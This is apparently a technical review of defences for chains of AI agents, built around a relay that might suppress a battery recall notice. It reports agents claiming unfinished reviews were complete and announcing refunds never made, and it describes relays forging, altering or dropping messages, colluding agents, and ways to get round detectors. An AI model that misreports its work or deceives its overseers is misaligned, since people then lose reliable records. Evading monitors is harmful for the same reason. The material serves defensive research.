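As relays are added, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches 5%, the frequency of the shared cause. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves more generally that extra voters cannot remove failures that affect most of them at once. The last column applies to a purchasing agent that holds the lot after any report of a recall. That rule keeps improving with more relays, but only because each relay in this example still has a 10% chance of mentioning the notice when the shared cause occurs.

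A majority vote of models can be wrong even when at least one of them is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Nobody can tell which model is right on a legal question without knowing the answer, but when relays disagree about a recall, a purchasing agent can pause the shipment and check without knowing which relay is right.

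An attacker can also create a shared failure. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, notes that a backdoor planted in a model during fine-tuning affects every agent that uses the resulting version. If three relays from different operators all use that version, they belong to one shared-failure group, just like three routes through one provider.

The same planted text may still compromise different models. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) found that injected instructions compromised GPT-5.2 in 37% of tests, Llama-4-Maverick in 35% and DeepSeek-R1 in 31%. Even if these failures were independent, at least two of the three models would be compromised about 27% of the time, hardly better than using DeepSeek-R1 alone, and all three about 4% of the time. A purchasing agent could therefore reduce its risk by shipping only when all three relays report no recall.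 This would help much less if all three relays read the same poisoned product page, and not at all if they got their information from a fourth relay that had already removed the notice.

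## Attaching evidence to what a relay reports

A compromised relay can write and sign a false report. Suppose it tells the purchasing agent, "The lot passed inspection, and the manufacturer's safety officer approved its release." The signature is valid because the relay wrote the message, and sending it over five routes would only deliver five copies of the same false report. To detect the lie, the purchasing agent needs evidence written by someone other than the relay.

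Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol that Ghosh published in October 2026, supplies evidence for a few kinds of claim. A separate service records what an agent does, and the agent attaches the relevant records to its message.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

An agent's report of its own work is often wrong even when nobody has attacked it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review sets of files and compared their final reports with transcripts of what they had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely, although a single distinctive line was enough to count a file as read. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted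 defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

Reading an agent's messages more carefully is of limited help in catching false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that announced refunds and bookings missing from the database. These false announcements made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. Language models that read the transcripts to judge whether the agent had succeeded scored at most 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, largely because they took confident closing words as evidence of success. On telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, false announcements made up only 3% of failures. Advani cautions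 that other differences between the tasks could explain part of that drop.

Both studies could identify false reports because they had records that did not depend on the agent's account. Companies often lack such records. Figuera points out in *Notarized Agents* (2026) that common monitoring products collect traces from inside the agent's process, so a compromised agent can omit, alter or fabricate them.

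### A log that the agent cannot write

PCM separates the agent from its records in four steps:

1. Before using a tool, the agent submits the call to the signer, a separate service that holds all the keys. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and logs the decision and any answer.
2. For calls that matter, a separate program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer.
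3. The agent drafts its message, attaches the log records that support each claim, and asks the signer to sign everything together. The signer adds the time and a nonce, and it signs only in the name of the agent that made the request.
4. The receiver's software checks the signature and the records against keys it already holds, without contacting anyone.

The log is append-only, which means nobody can change or remove an old entry without breaking its mathematical link to the other entries. The design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging web certificates, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe in *RFC 9162*. It uses a Merkle tree, the same structure that lets a reader verify a quotation from a signed document.

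Suppose the log has four entries about a refund:

| Entry | What it records | Its hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent asks for permission to refund order 81 | *a* |
| 2 | The signer puts the request to Alice, a manager | *b* |
| 3 | Alice approves | *c* |
| 4 | The signer issues the permission | *d* |

The signer hashes the entries in pairs and then hashes the results:

*g* = H(*a*, *b*), *h* = H(*c*, *d*), *k* = H(*g*, *h*)

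It signs the final value, *k*, together with the number of entries. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the agent sends the entry with two hashes, *d* and *g*. The receiver computes *c* from the entry, combines it with *d* to get *h*, and combines *g* with *h* to get *k*. If the result matches the signed value, Alice's approval is in the log. If the agent has changed "refuses" to "approves", the receiver gets a different *c* and so a different *k*. This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays short as the log grows, with only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a log of a million entries.

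When the signer adds a fifth entry with hash *e*, the new final value is H(*k*, *e*). Anyone who kept *k* can use *e* to check that the four old entries have not changed. A dishonest signer could still keep two logs and show each receiver a different one, so Laurie and colleagues say that users must treat a log as a trusted third party. PCM can reduce this risk with witnesses, independent parties that countersign a new final value only if it is consistent with those they saw before.

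### Proven, unproven or failed

PCM marks a claim as proven only if a record from someone other than the agent establishes that exact claim. A claim is unproven if it has no evidence, rests on the agent's word or cannot be matched with certainty. A claim has failed if the records contradict it, its evidence fails verification or it is malformed.

An inclusion proof alone does not prove a claim. An agent may run a test itself and report success to the signer, which logs the report. The proof for that entry is valid, but it shows only that the agent reported success. The signer therefore labels each result with who reported it, and the receiver counts a result only if an executor supplied it. The agent cannot change the label, because the signer sets it after checking the caller's identity.

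The agent also chooses the names of its own calls. It could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file, get Alice to approve the request, and later cite her approval as if it covered the refund. PCM prevents this by requiring three linked records: Alice's answer, the question she answered, and the call the question was about. An approval does not count if it comes from another agent or from a person whose own agent made the call.

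In Ghosh's running example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. Alice has permitted refunds of up to $200 on that order for one hour. The table shows how B's software responds to several versions of the request.

| What agent A sends | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The request with Alice's approval | Accept | The records prove her approval, and $120 is within the limit |
| The same, plus "the refund tests passed" with no evidence | Accept as unproven | The test claim rests on A's word |
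| The same, plus A's own report of the test result | Accept as unproven | A reported the result itself |
| The same, plus an executor's record of the test result | Accept | The executor ran the tests |
| The approval with one record hash changed | Reject | The hash does not match the record |
| A request for $500 with the same approval | Reject | The amount exceeds the limit |

The software rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If none fails but some lack proof, it accepts the message as unproven, and B should treat the claims that lack proof as A's testimony.

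### Permission that can only narrow

Alice's $200 limit is part of a grant, a signed permission that names the agent, the kind of request, the conditions and an expiry time. A named person must approve the exact terms of the first grant in a chain, and that grant lasts at most 24 hours. If the person allows it, the agent may ask the signer to pass a narrower grant to another agent.

Suppose Alice lets agent A delegate, and A requests a grant for agent C. The signer compares each of Alice's conditions with the new ones:

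| Alice's condition | Condition in C's grant | Does the signer allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most $200 | At most $150 | Yes |
| At most $200 | At most $300 | No |
| Order 81 only | None | No, because a missing condition widens the grant |
| Order 81 only | Order number at least 81 and at most 81 | No, although the meaning is the same |

The last refusal is deliberately strict, since a fixed table of comparisons gives the same answer in every program. If *S*₀ is the set of requests that Alice allowed and *Sₙ* is the set that the last agent may make, these checks guarantee that

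*Sₙ* ⊆ … ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀

The receiver repeats the comparison, so a faulty signer cannot widen a grant unnoticed. But a compromised agent can still request anything inside the grant. For example, it could request a $200 refund on order 81 that the customer never asked for, and PCM would accept the request.

### The recall notice

PCM currently recognises only four types of claim. Applied to the battery lot, they would give the purchasing agent uneven protection.

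| Claim type | What the relay could prove | What would still rest on its word |
|---|---|---|
| A named person approved a call | The safety officer approved the release of this lot | Whether the officer had read the inspection report |
| The agent reached a host | An executor connected to the recall database | What the database answered |
| The agent wrote a file | It saved a report with exactly these bytes | Whether the report is true |
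| A software test passed | A test of the battery controller's code succeeded | Whether the batteries are safe |

The approval claim would stop the relay from inventing the manufacturer's consent, provided the purchasing agent trusts the signer that recorded the approval and that signer can reliably identify the safety officer. An approval for last month's lot would then fail, because PCM can require the approved details to match the current request exactly.

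The claim "The lot passed inspection" fits none of the four types. Adding a type for it would require an exact rule for when a record proves such a claim. A rule for recall lookups seems feasible, since an executor could query the database and record the lot number and the answer. A rule for physical inspections is harder, because a thermometer reading is independent only if it reaches the signer without passing through the inspection agent.

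The relay also can't present the inspection agent's evidence as its own. PCM requires evidence to come from the sender's own session and rejects messages addressed to a different receiver. The inspection agent would have to address its message to the purchasing agent and have the relay forward it unopened, but the relay could still discard it.

A receiver can at least detect when proof is missing. In PCM, a request's definition can list the claims the request must contain, so an order to dispatch batteries could require the safety officer's approval. In strict mode, the receiver's software rejects the order if that approval is missing. This is like requiring a signed report for every lot.

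### How many false claims got through

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were false. These fell into 16 classes, including invented events, altered records, replayed messages, widened grants and misleading spellings of web addresses. The underlying events were real: test suites passed or failed, programs wrote files and fetched pages, and approvers answered requests. The labels were based on what had happened, not on any verifier's opinion.

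PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, accepted 76 as unproven and fully accepted 10. All 10 relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing run of a test suite, but the code had since changed and the suite had failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that a program had since overwritten.

The overall error rate of 1.4% understates how often this weakness would cause errors in an attack. The benchmark had only ten messages of exactly this kind, and PCM accepted all of them. An attacker who knew about this weakness would use outdated evidence.

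Ghosh compared PCM with plain A2A and with models of six deployed protocols, one of which adds signed agent cards to A2A. The table also includes a combination of three of these models.

| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A: nothing about the content | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | 712 |
| uAgents: the sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
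| HTTP Message Signatures with replay checks | 682 |
| SCITT, a standard for logging supply-chain statements: whether records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent: signed purchase mandates | 509 |
| AP2: signed purchase mandates | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP signatures together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The SCITT result shows why a log is not enough. SCITT detected evidence missing from the log, but it has no rule connecting a claim to a record, so a sender could support a false claim with a genuine record of something else. AP2 caught most false claims of authority but none of the 450 lies about tests, websites and files, which it was never meant to check. AP2's total may also overstate its performance, since it rejected 63 false approvals only because the dataset lacked values the model needed. Without those rejections, it would have accepted 567.

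The comparison deserves caution because PCM's author, Ghosh, also wrote the benchmark, chose the classes of lies and built the competing models. Those models follow the protocols' specifications but do not run their software, and Ghosh added them after seeing PCM's results. Ghosh also used the benchmark to improve PCM. On an earlier set of 687 false messages, PCM accepted 23, including some that used approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50. Ghosh fixed the faults behind 13 of the 23, added more messages and ran the test again. Other researchers have not yet shown how PCM performs against lies that Ghosh did not anticipate.

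PCM also missed two of the four goals Ghosh set in advance. It accepted some lies, and it proved 97.4% of properly supported honest claims, short of the 99% goal. Both misses involved an agent that truthfully claimed to have reached a website, but the page it requested did not exist. The executor recorded an error, so the claim failed and PCM rejected the message. For the same reason, PCM could reject a warning from a relay that honestly reports a missing recall page. As with a failed signature, the purchasing agent should then hold the lot and ask again.

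Checking adds little overhead. A message with one claim is about 4 to 6 kilobytes, and the receiver verifies it in roughly a millisecond. The sender may have to wait about a second for the log to cover its latest records.

### Who runs the signer

PCM replaces trust in the agent with trust in the signer. Anyone who steals the signer's key can write messages in any agent's name, issue grants that no person approved and create records of events that never happened. Witnesses help only with the log, because they do not countersign messages or grants. The receiver must also trust the executors. If an executor recorded an ordinary web request under the name of a command-line tool, a successful request could pass as a successful software test.

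PCM therefore works better when the relay's operator is honest. If text on a web page takes over the relay, a signer on a separate machine will still record what the relay does. But an operator that earns a commission on every dispatched order and also runs the signer can produce whatever records it needs. The purchasing agent should accept only signers that the relay's operator does not control.

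This dependence on the operator would end if the service that the agent calls signed the record instead. Under Figuera's Sello protocol, a recall database would sign a receipt for each query and publish it in a public log. The relay's operator could not forge the receipt without the database's key. However, Sello encrypts each receipt for the agent's owner, so it mainly helps a company check its own agent when it runs on someone else's servers. A buyer dealing with another company's relay could not read the receipts without that company's help. Services also have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera reports that none do yet.

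### Old events and missing records

The ten accepted lies reflect a limit that Ghosh acknowledges. PCM proves that an event happened but not that its result still holds. For example, if the safety officer approves a lot on Monday and the manufacturer recalls it on Wednesday, the relay can still attach Monday's approval with valid proofs on Thursday.

The purchasing agent can reduce this risk by setting a maximum age for evidence. It should measure the age of the oldest record attached to a claim, since the relay could add newer ones to make the evidence look fresh. Ghosh also proposes that a later version include every record from the sender's session between the cited event and the message, which would reveal a test that passed and later failed. Those records would not reveal the recall, because the manufacturer's announcement never enters the relay's session. The purchasing agent needs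 a new query to the recall database shortly before it orders.

The relay also chooses which records to attach. Suppose it queries the manufacturer's database, which lists a recall, and then a reseller's database, which does not. It can attach only the genuine record of the second query and write, "I found no recall." Selective disclosure is legitimately used to let an agent prove one action without revealing everything else it did, but it also means the attached records cannot prove that the agent did nothing else.

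A checker with the complete set of records can do more. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent's tools keeps a signed receipt for every call and compares the agent's statements with the receipts. In tests on simulated responses with planted errors, it caught 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. But the same software produces the receipts and holds the secret key needed to check them, so a purchasing agent at another company would have to trust the relay's operator to run the check honestly. Sello has a similar weakness, because a log can return some valid receipts and withhold others, and an agent that never makes a call leaves no receipt.

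### Disclosures that leave no record

PCM and similar systems work best when a disclosure comes from a tool call. Many disclosures do not.

| Disclosure | Independent record that might exist | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The database lists this lot" | The query and the answer | Whether the database is right |
| "I could not open the recall page" | The failed request | Whether the information was available elsewhere |
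| "I skipped the casing test" | None, unless someone has a list of required tests | Why the agent skipped it |
| "The welds look weak to me" | The photographs it examined | Whether its judgement is sound |
| "My operator earns a commission" | A contract, which no tool call would reveal | Whether the commission affected the report |

Skipped work is hard to prove because the evidence is a missing record. Smyth and colleagues could identify unread files only because they had the full file list and a complete transcript. To find skipped tests for the battery lot, someone would need a list of required tests and every inspection record, not just those the inspection agent attached.

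A different problem is that the evidence attached to a judgement may not show whether the judgement is correct. Basu's system labels a statement such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline" as an inference and checks that the emails behind it exist, but it cannot check whether Alice is worried. Similarly, a log could prove that the inspection agent examined twelve photographs of the welds, but not that its doubts about them were justified.

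Ghosh suggests labelling each claim as either proven or "the sender says" before the receiver's model reads it. An honest but unproven doubt about the welds would then get the weaker label, perhaps next to a proven approval from the safety officer, and the purchasing agent might give it too little weight. The purchasing agent should demand proof for claims that would let the lot ship, but not for warnings against shipping it, because a needless delay usually does less harm than a defective lot.

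## Finding the relay that failed

If the recalled batteries ship anyway, the buyer needs to know which agent removed or weakened the notice, both to stop using that agent and to avoid blaming an honest one. Ordinary logs are poor evidence because the relay's operator holds the relay's log, and the buyer has to trust the operator not to have altered it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compared a range of systems that record what agents do and found none whose description mentions signed traces or protection against later changes.

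Laws and colleagues designed a signed record for chains of agents, which they call a verified execution trace, and an auditor that reads it.

### A signed trace of the recall notice

Each message in the trace has ten fields: the task's identifier, the time, the step number, the deadline, the sender, the receiver, the result of this step, the remaining work, the list of agents allowed to take part, and the hash of the previous message. The sender of message *mᵢ* computes

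σᵢ = Sign(H(*mᵢ*))

with its private key. Since *mᵢ* contains H(*mᵢ₋₁*), each signature also covers the message before it, and through that message the whole history.

In the battery case, the buyer opens the task and three hops follow.

| Message | From and to | Result of this step | Remaining work | Hash included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer to inspection agent | None | Check the lot, then order it if it may ship | None |
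| 1 | Inspection agent to relay | "This batch is under recall. It must not ship until the manufacturer confirms the repair." | Report to the purchasing agent and decide on the order | H(*m*₀) |
| 2 | Relay to purchasing agent | The relay's summary | Decide on the order | H(*m*₁) |
| 3 | Purchasing agent to buyer | "Order on hold" | None | H(*m*₂) |

Each agent adds its signed message to the trace and forwards all of it. The purchasing agent therefore gets the inspection agent's exact words along with the relay's summary, so the notice is in effect signed end to end. This helps only if the purchasing agent's software shows those words to the model that makes the decision.

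The purchasing agent can check the trace in two ways. Sender verification checks the relay's signature on message 2 and the buyer's on message 0. Full-trace verification checks every signature and hash. Either way, the agent also confirms that the deadline and the list of allowed agents match the buyer's original, and that it has not already accepted this step of the task. Laws and colleagues found that both methods took negligible time compared with the language model calls, so they recommend checking the full trace.

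### When the relay edits or removes an entry

If the relay changes "must not ship" to "may ship" in message 1, the inspection agent's signature no longer matches the text. A purchasing agent that checks the full trace rejects the message before ordering. One that checks only the sender finds a valid signature from the relay and proceeds, and nobody discovers the edit unless someone audits the trace later.

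If the relay removes message 1, message 2 still contains the missing message's hash. A careful relay would avoid this by labelling its own message as step 1 and including the hash of the buyer's message, message 0, instead. Every signature and hash in the shortened trace would then be valid. Message 0 would still expose the relay, because the buyer addressed it to the inspection agent, not the relay.

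Laws and colleagues have the auditor compare each message's receiver with the next message's sender, but they do not include this in the checks that agents make on receipt. A purchasing agent that made only the listed checks could therefore act on the shortened trace. The comparison takes almost no effort, so the purchasing agent should make it too.

The relay cannot add an entry from the manufacturer without the manufacturer's key. It can still write "The manufacturer confirmed the repair this morning" in its own entry, which will pass every signature check even if the confirmation never happened.

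### One suspect or two

Some violations can be traced to a single agent. Suppose the buyer sets a deadline of Thursday noon and the relay signs a message giving Friday noon. The auditor can compare the two signed messages, and only the relay could have signed the second.

A failed signature usually implicates two agents. If the purchasing agent reports that the relay sent an altered message 1, the relay can reply that it forwarded the genuine one and that the purchasing agent altered its own copy. The auditor saw neither the sending nor the arrival. Laws and colleagues note that settling the dispute would require a trusted third party to watch every exchange, so the auditor attributes the failure to the link between the two agents and names both.

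At least one of the two agents the auditor names is provably malicious if messages between honest agents always arrive unaltered. On a real network that occasionally corrupts or loses a message, the auditor could name two innocent agents.

An auditor can use repeated cases to tell which agent in a flagged pair is at fault. A hostile relay that works with ten buyers' agents will appear in flagged pairs with many of them, while each of those agents will have a clean record with its other partners. But if the relay and the buyer's agent deal only with each other, they will stay equally suspect however many cases the auditor sees.

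### Conflicting versions and missing messages

A relay might sign two versions of message 2, sending "The lot is in stock" to the purchasing agent and keeping an accurate summary to show the auditor. Each version is valid when the auditor examines it separately.

The auditor finds the conflict by asking every agent on the buyer's list for all the versions of the trace it has seen. The purchasing agent hands over the false one. An honest agent acts only once on each step of a task, so it never signs two different messages for the same step. The relay's two signatures therefore prove that it is malicious. The relay can refuse to cooperate, but that doesn't help it once an honest agent has received the false version. Laws and colleagues guarantee that the auditor can detect such a fork, but they don't guarantee that anyone can prevent it.

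The auditor also uses these histories if the relay drops the task. When the deadline passes without a result, the auditor looks for the longest valid trace that any agent holds. Here the inspection agent's trace ends with message 1, addressed to the relay. Either the inspection agent never sent the message or the relay never acted on it, so the auditor names both agents.

The relay could respond by producing a backdated message 2 and claiming to have sent it on time. The longest trace would then end with a message to the purchasing agent, so the auditor would name the relay and the purchasing agent. The relay can choose which honest neighbour is named with it, but it cannot avoid being named itself.

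### Why the buyer cannot simply probe the route

Network engineers can locate a fault without signed histories if they know the route. Suppose packets disappear somewhere along 16 links. The sender asks the device at the midpoint to confirm what it receives. If the packets reach it, the fault is in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating the test on the faulty half narrows the fault to one link after four rounds, which again leaves two suspects, the devices at either end of that link.

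Laws and colleagues point out that such methods assume a known path. In the systems they study, each agent chooses the next as it goes, so the buyer doesn't know beforehand which agents will handle the task or whom to ask. The signed trace shows the route only after the agents have used it, and the next task may take a different one.

In a fixed chain like the battery example, the buyer could send test recalls and see where they stop, as long as a hostile relay could not tell the tests from real recalls.

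### When every signature is valid

A relay can follow the protocol and still sign a misleading summary, so Laws and colleagues add a second stage in which a language model reads the trace after the cryptographic checks. Software removes the signatures and hashes and lists, for each step, the task the agent received, the part it chose to do itself, the result, and the work it passed on. The software also adds the number of hops and the total time, which can reveal an agent that wastes hops and time.

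In the battery case, the model would see these results one after the other:

- Inspection agent: "This batch is under recall. It must not ship until the manufacturer confirms the repair."
- Relay: "Inspection complete. The lot is in stock."

A reader who has both can easily see the contradiction. The message "There is a recall notice on this lot. You may want to check with the manufacturer" is harder to judge, because an honest relay could well have written it. If the inspection agent itself lied, the trace may contain nothing that contradicts the lie.

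### The 98% result by type of attack

Laws and colleagues ran the auditor on traces from their own attacks, using gpt-6.1-sol for both the agents and the auditor. They counted an audit as a success if the hostile agent was among those blamed. To calculate precision, they divided each success by the number of agents blamed, so blaming the hostile agent and one other scores 50%.

| Attack | What detected it | Hostile agent among those blamed | Precision |
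|---|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | Model | 100% | 100% |
| Delegated falsification | Model | 99% | 99% |
| Intermediate falsification | Model | 83% | 83% |
| Task rewriting | Trace checks | 100% | 50% |
| Tampering with the record of completed work | Trace checks | 100% | 50% |
| Passing the task to the least capable agent | Model | 92% | 92% |
| Sending the task out and demanding it back | Model | 100% | 100% |
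| Padding the task with long text | Trace checks | 100% | 50% |
| Rewriting the task to become its coordinator | Trace checks | 100% | 50% |
| Four ways of extracting private information | Model | 100% each | 100% each |
| Average of all 13 attacks | | 98% | 83% |

The 98% average includes four attacks for which the auditor named both the guilty agent and an innocent one. However, agents that checked the full trace caught those four attacks while the task was still running.

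The auditor did worst on intermediate falsification, where an agent passes on a false finding. This is the attack most like a misleading summary. But agents in these tests held private information, so a false finding did not always contradict something in the trace. A relay that misreports a signed recall notice should be easier to catch.

The instructions given to the model also mattered. Laws and colleagues compared theirs with instructions adapted from Who&When, a benchmark for finding the agent behind an ordinary failure. On seven of the attacks, the model found the hostile agent 64% of the time with the adapted instructions and 96% of the time with theirs. The gap was largest when the hostile agent asked another agent for its stored memories. The model found that agent 14% of the time with the adapted instructions and 100% of the time with theirs. This attack can leave the answer correct,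 so a model looking for the agent behind a wrong answer can easily miss it. Adding a list of the possible attacks raised the average only from 96% to 97%.

### Nobody tested the auditor on clean traces

The auditing model assumes that an attack took place. Laws and colleagues describe telling it that at most one agent is hostile, but in their published prompt they tell it that exactly one is. It must name an agent even if none looks obviously malicious. When the trace contains no attack, a model that follows these instructions will always accuse an innocent agent.

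The experiments did not measure false accusations. Runs without an attacker served as a baseline for the attacks and to measure the protocol's overhead, but the paper reports no audits of those runs. Its justification is that a user calls in the auditor after something has gone wrong, but honest relays also lose recall notices. Suppose buyers submit 1,000 traces in which a recall went missing, and attackers caused 100 of the losses. If the auditor correctly names the attacker in 98 of those 100 cases but also names a relay in each of the other 900, only about one accusation in ten is correct.

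Research on ordinary failures has a similar gap. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark for finding the responsible agent, calculates accuracy only from failed traces.

Accidental errors also seem harder to trace than planted attacks. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) cites results on Who&When, a dataset of logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method in the original 2025 study identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%. Newer models may well do better.

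Naming one agent can also hide a shared failure. *AUDITA* (2026) reports that in 58.7% of the Who&When traces, the benchmark attributes the failure to one agent although another, whose role was to verify or coordinate, stayed silent through the decisive error. A purchasing agent would similarly share the failure if it received the signed recall notice but trusted the relay's favorable summary and placed the order.

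Before relying on accusations like these, an operator should let the auditor answer "nobody" and test it on clean traces and on traces where an honest relay lost the notice.

### Trust scores from a model's attention

Other detectors try to catch a hostile agent while the agents are still working. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's attention, which is the weight the model gives each earlier piece of text as it processes the next. The model has several attention heads, each computing its own set of these weights in parallel.

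The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, each either sound or faulty in exactly one way: false, inconsistent, off topic, biased, unclear or badly written. They ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a simple classifier for each fault on the attention from the model's 32 heads. During a run, this separate model reads every message between agents, and the system blocks any message that scores too high for any of the six faults.

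With Llama 3.1 agents on four sets of tasks, the system caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages. A language model asked to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68%. The attention scores took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.71 seconds for the ratings.

The system also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attacker, counting only runs that reached the right answer. If one message in a hundred is malicious and the system catches 85% of those while flagging 7% of the rest, only about 11% of its flags are correct. A filter that blocks 7% of honest messages may also drop 7% of genuine recall notices, much as a careless relay would.

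The six faults don't include omitting a warning. The message "Inspection complete. The lot is in stock" can leave one out and still be clear, relevant, well written and true. An invented repair confirmation is a factual error, but the classifiers handle that fault worst. On the researchers' own data, the chosen threshold for factual errors flagged 33% of messages that had none, compared with 2% to 10% for the other faults. The researchers added a model with web search for borderline cases, but a search is unlikely to show whether a manufacturer has repaired one particular lot.

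He and colleagues also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent that has more than 80% of its messages flagged over 20 queries. In their tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agents. But a relay that suppresses one recall in a hundred would have about 8% of its messages flagged at the rates above, hardly more than an honest relay would.

The researchers discuss attackers who know about the detector but did not test it against any. They think such an attacker would need access to the running system to refine its messages. That seems optimistic, since the method uses an open-weights model and the researchers link to their code and data, so an attacker could train a similar detector and practise against it.

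### Questioning agents that hide their intentions

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, a detector for agents that appear to cooperate while steering the group wrong. It uses only what agents write. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty and humility, and updates the scores as the conversation continues. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, the system asks it a series of increasingly pointed questions, based on a police interrogation technique, and checks for inconsistent answers.

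The researchers tested this on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, each with one hidden attacker. The ranges cover three ways of organising the agents.

| Hidden behaviour | Attackers found | Accused agents that were attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for a worse option | 74–78% | 81–84% |
| Presents invented facts as common knowledge | 66–68% | 77–79% |
| Shifts the group to a different question | 66–70% | 77–79% |
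| Delays with needless detail | 56–64% | 75–78% |

Every test conversation included an attacker, yet roughly one accusation in five was wrong. Without tests on attacker-free conversations, an operator can't use these figures either to estimate how many honest agents the system would accuse in normal use. Delay was the hardest behaviour to detect, which is a problem for a recall notice that has to arrive before the lorry leaves.

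AgentXposed did less well in a later test. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, tested both AgentXposed and their own defence on planted instructions, tool attacks and poisoned memories. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded after three rounds of discussion, with no defence and with AgentXposed removing the agents it suspected.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, AgentXposed | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, AgentXposed |
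|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 49.0% | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| Planted instructions, knowledge questions | 41.0% | 40.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Planted instructions, mathematics | 18.0% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 50.3% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 25.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, AgentXposed helped in some cases, made almost no difference in others and nearly doubled the attacks' success on mathematics with GPT-4o-mini. They had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and they used attacks other than the four AgentXposed was designed for. Still, an operator should not expect the original detection rates to carry over to new attacks.

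They also found that removing the attacker may come too late, because honest agents that have accepted a false claim keep repeating it. If the purchasing agent has already stored "The manufacturer confirmed the repair" in its memory, removing the relay leaves the false confirmation there, and the purchasing agent may now look like the source of the lie.

### Agents that cover for each other

The signed trace's guarantees depend on hostile agents not colluding. Suppose the recall notice passes through two relays that belong to the same operator. The first edits the inspection agent's entry, and the second accepts the broken signature. The purchasing agent then rejects the trace, and under the rule for failed signatures the auditor names the second relay and the purchasing agent. The first relay escapes blame for the edit, and the operator can replace the second under a new name.

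The inspection agent's signature still protects its words in this case. Collusion mainly makes blame harder to assign, and the model stage doesn't fix that because it names only one agent.

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, refers to METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when it describes agents that coordinate over message boards. The paper argues that an auditor needs an explicit statement of the agents' intended goal and an efficient way to work out what would have happened if some of them had acted differently. For the battery order, the auditor would ask whether the lot would still have shipped if the first relay had been honest, if the second had been, or if both had been.

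### What a full trace exposes

A full trace gives every agent in the chain everything the earlier agents wrote. The purchasing agent needs the recall notice but perhaps not the names of the inspector's other customers or the results of unrelated tests. The auditor also receives all this, and if it uses a commercial model, the model's provider does too. A company that hired a relay to keep such details from the buyer cannot use the trace as designed.

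Leaving out details weakens the audit. *Audit Without Verification* cites a 2026 benchmark in which full execution traces improved the identification of responsible agents by up to 76% over partial traces. A possible compromise, built on quotable signatures, would send the inspection agent's recall notice in full and the rest of its report only as hashes. The auditor could request the hidden text in a dispute.

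*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) instead builds traceability into the text as agents generate it, so an auditor can recover which agent contributed what without relying only on logs. This could help show which agent wrote a false confirmation, but it helps little when an agent drops a recall, because that leaves no text to trace.

### Auditing before the lorry leaves

The purchasing agent checks the full trace before it acts, so those checks can stop a shipment. The model stage normally runs after the task has finished, and only if the buyer suspects something. A buyer who receives recalled batteries and a summary that doesn't mention the recall has no reason to suspect anything until a battery overheats.

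The audit is fast enough to run before an order is placed. The auditing model took 3.3 seconds on average, while a normal task with gpt-6.1-sol took about 45 seconds. The purchasing agent could submit the trace just before any irreversible order and hold the lot if the relay's summary contradicts the inspection agent's signed notice. The auditor would not need to determine whether the relay was hostile or careless. Because most of the traces would be clean, it would have to be instructed to check whether the summary matches the notice, not to identify a guilty agent.
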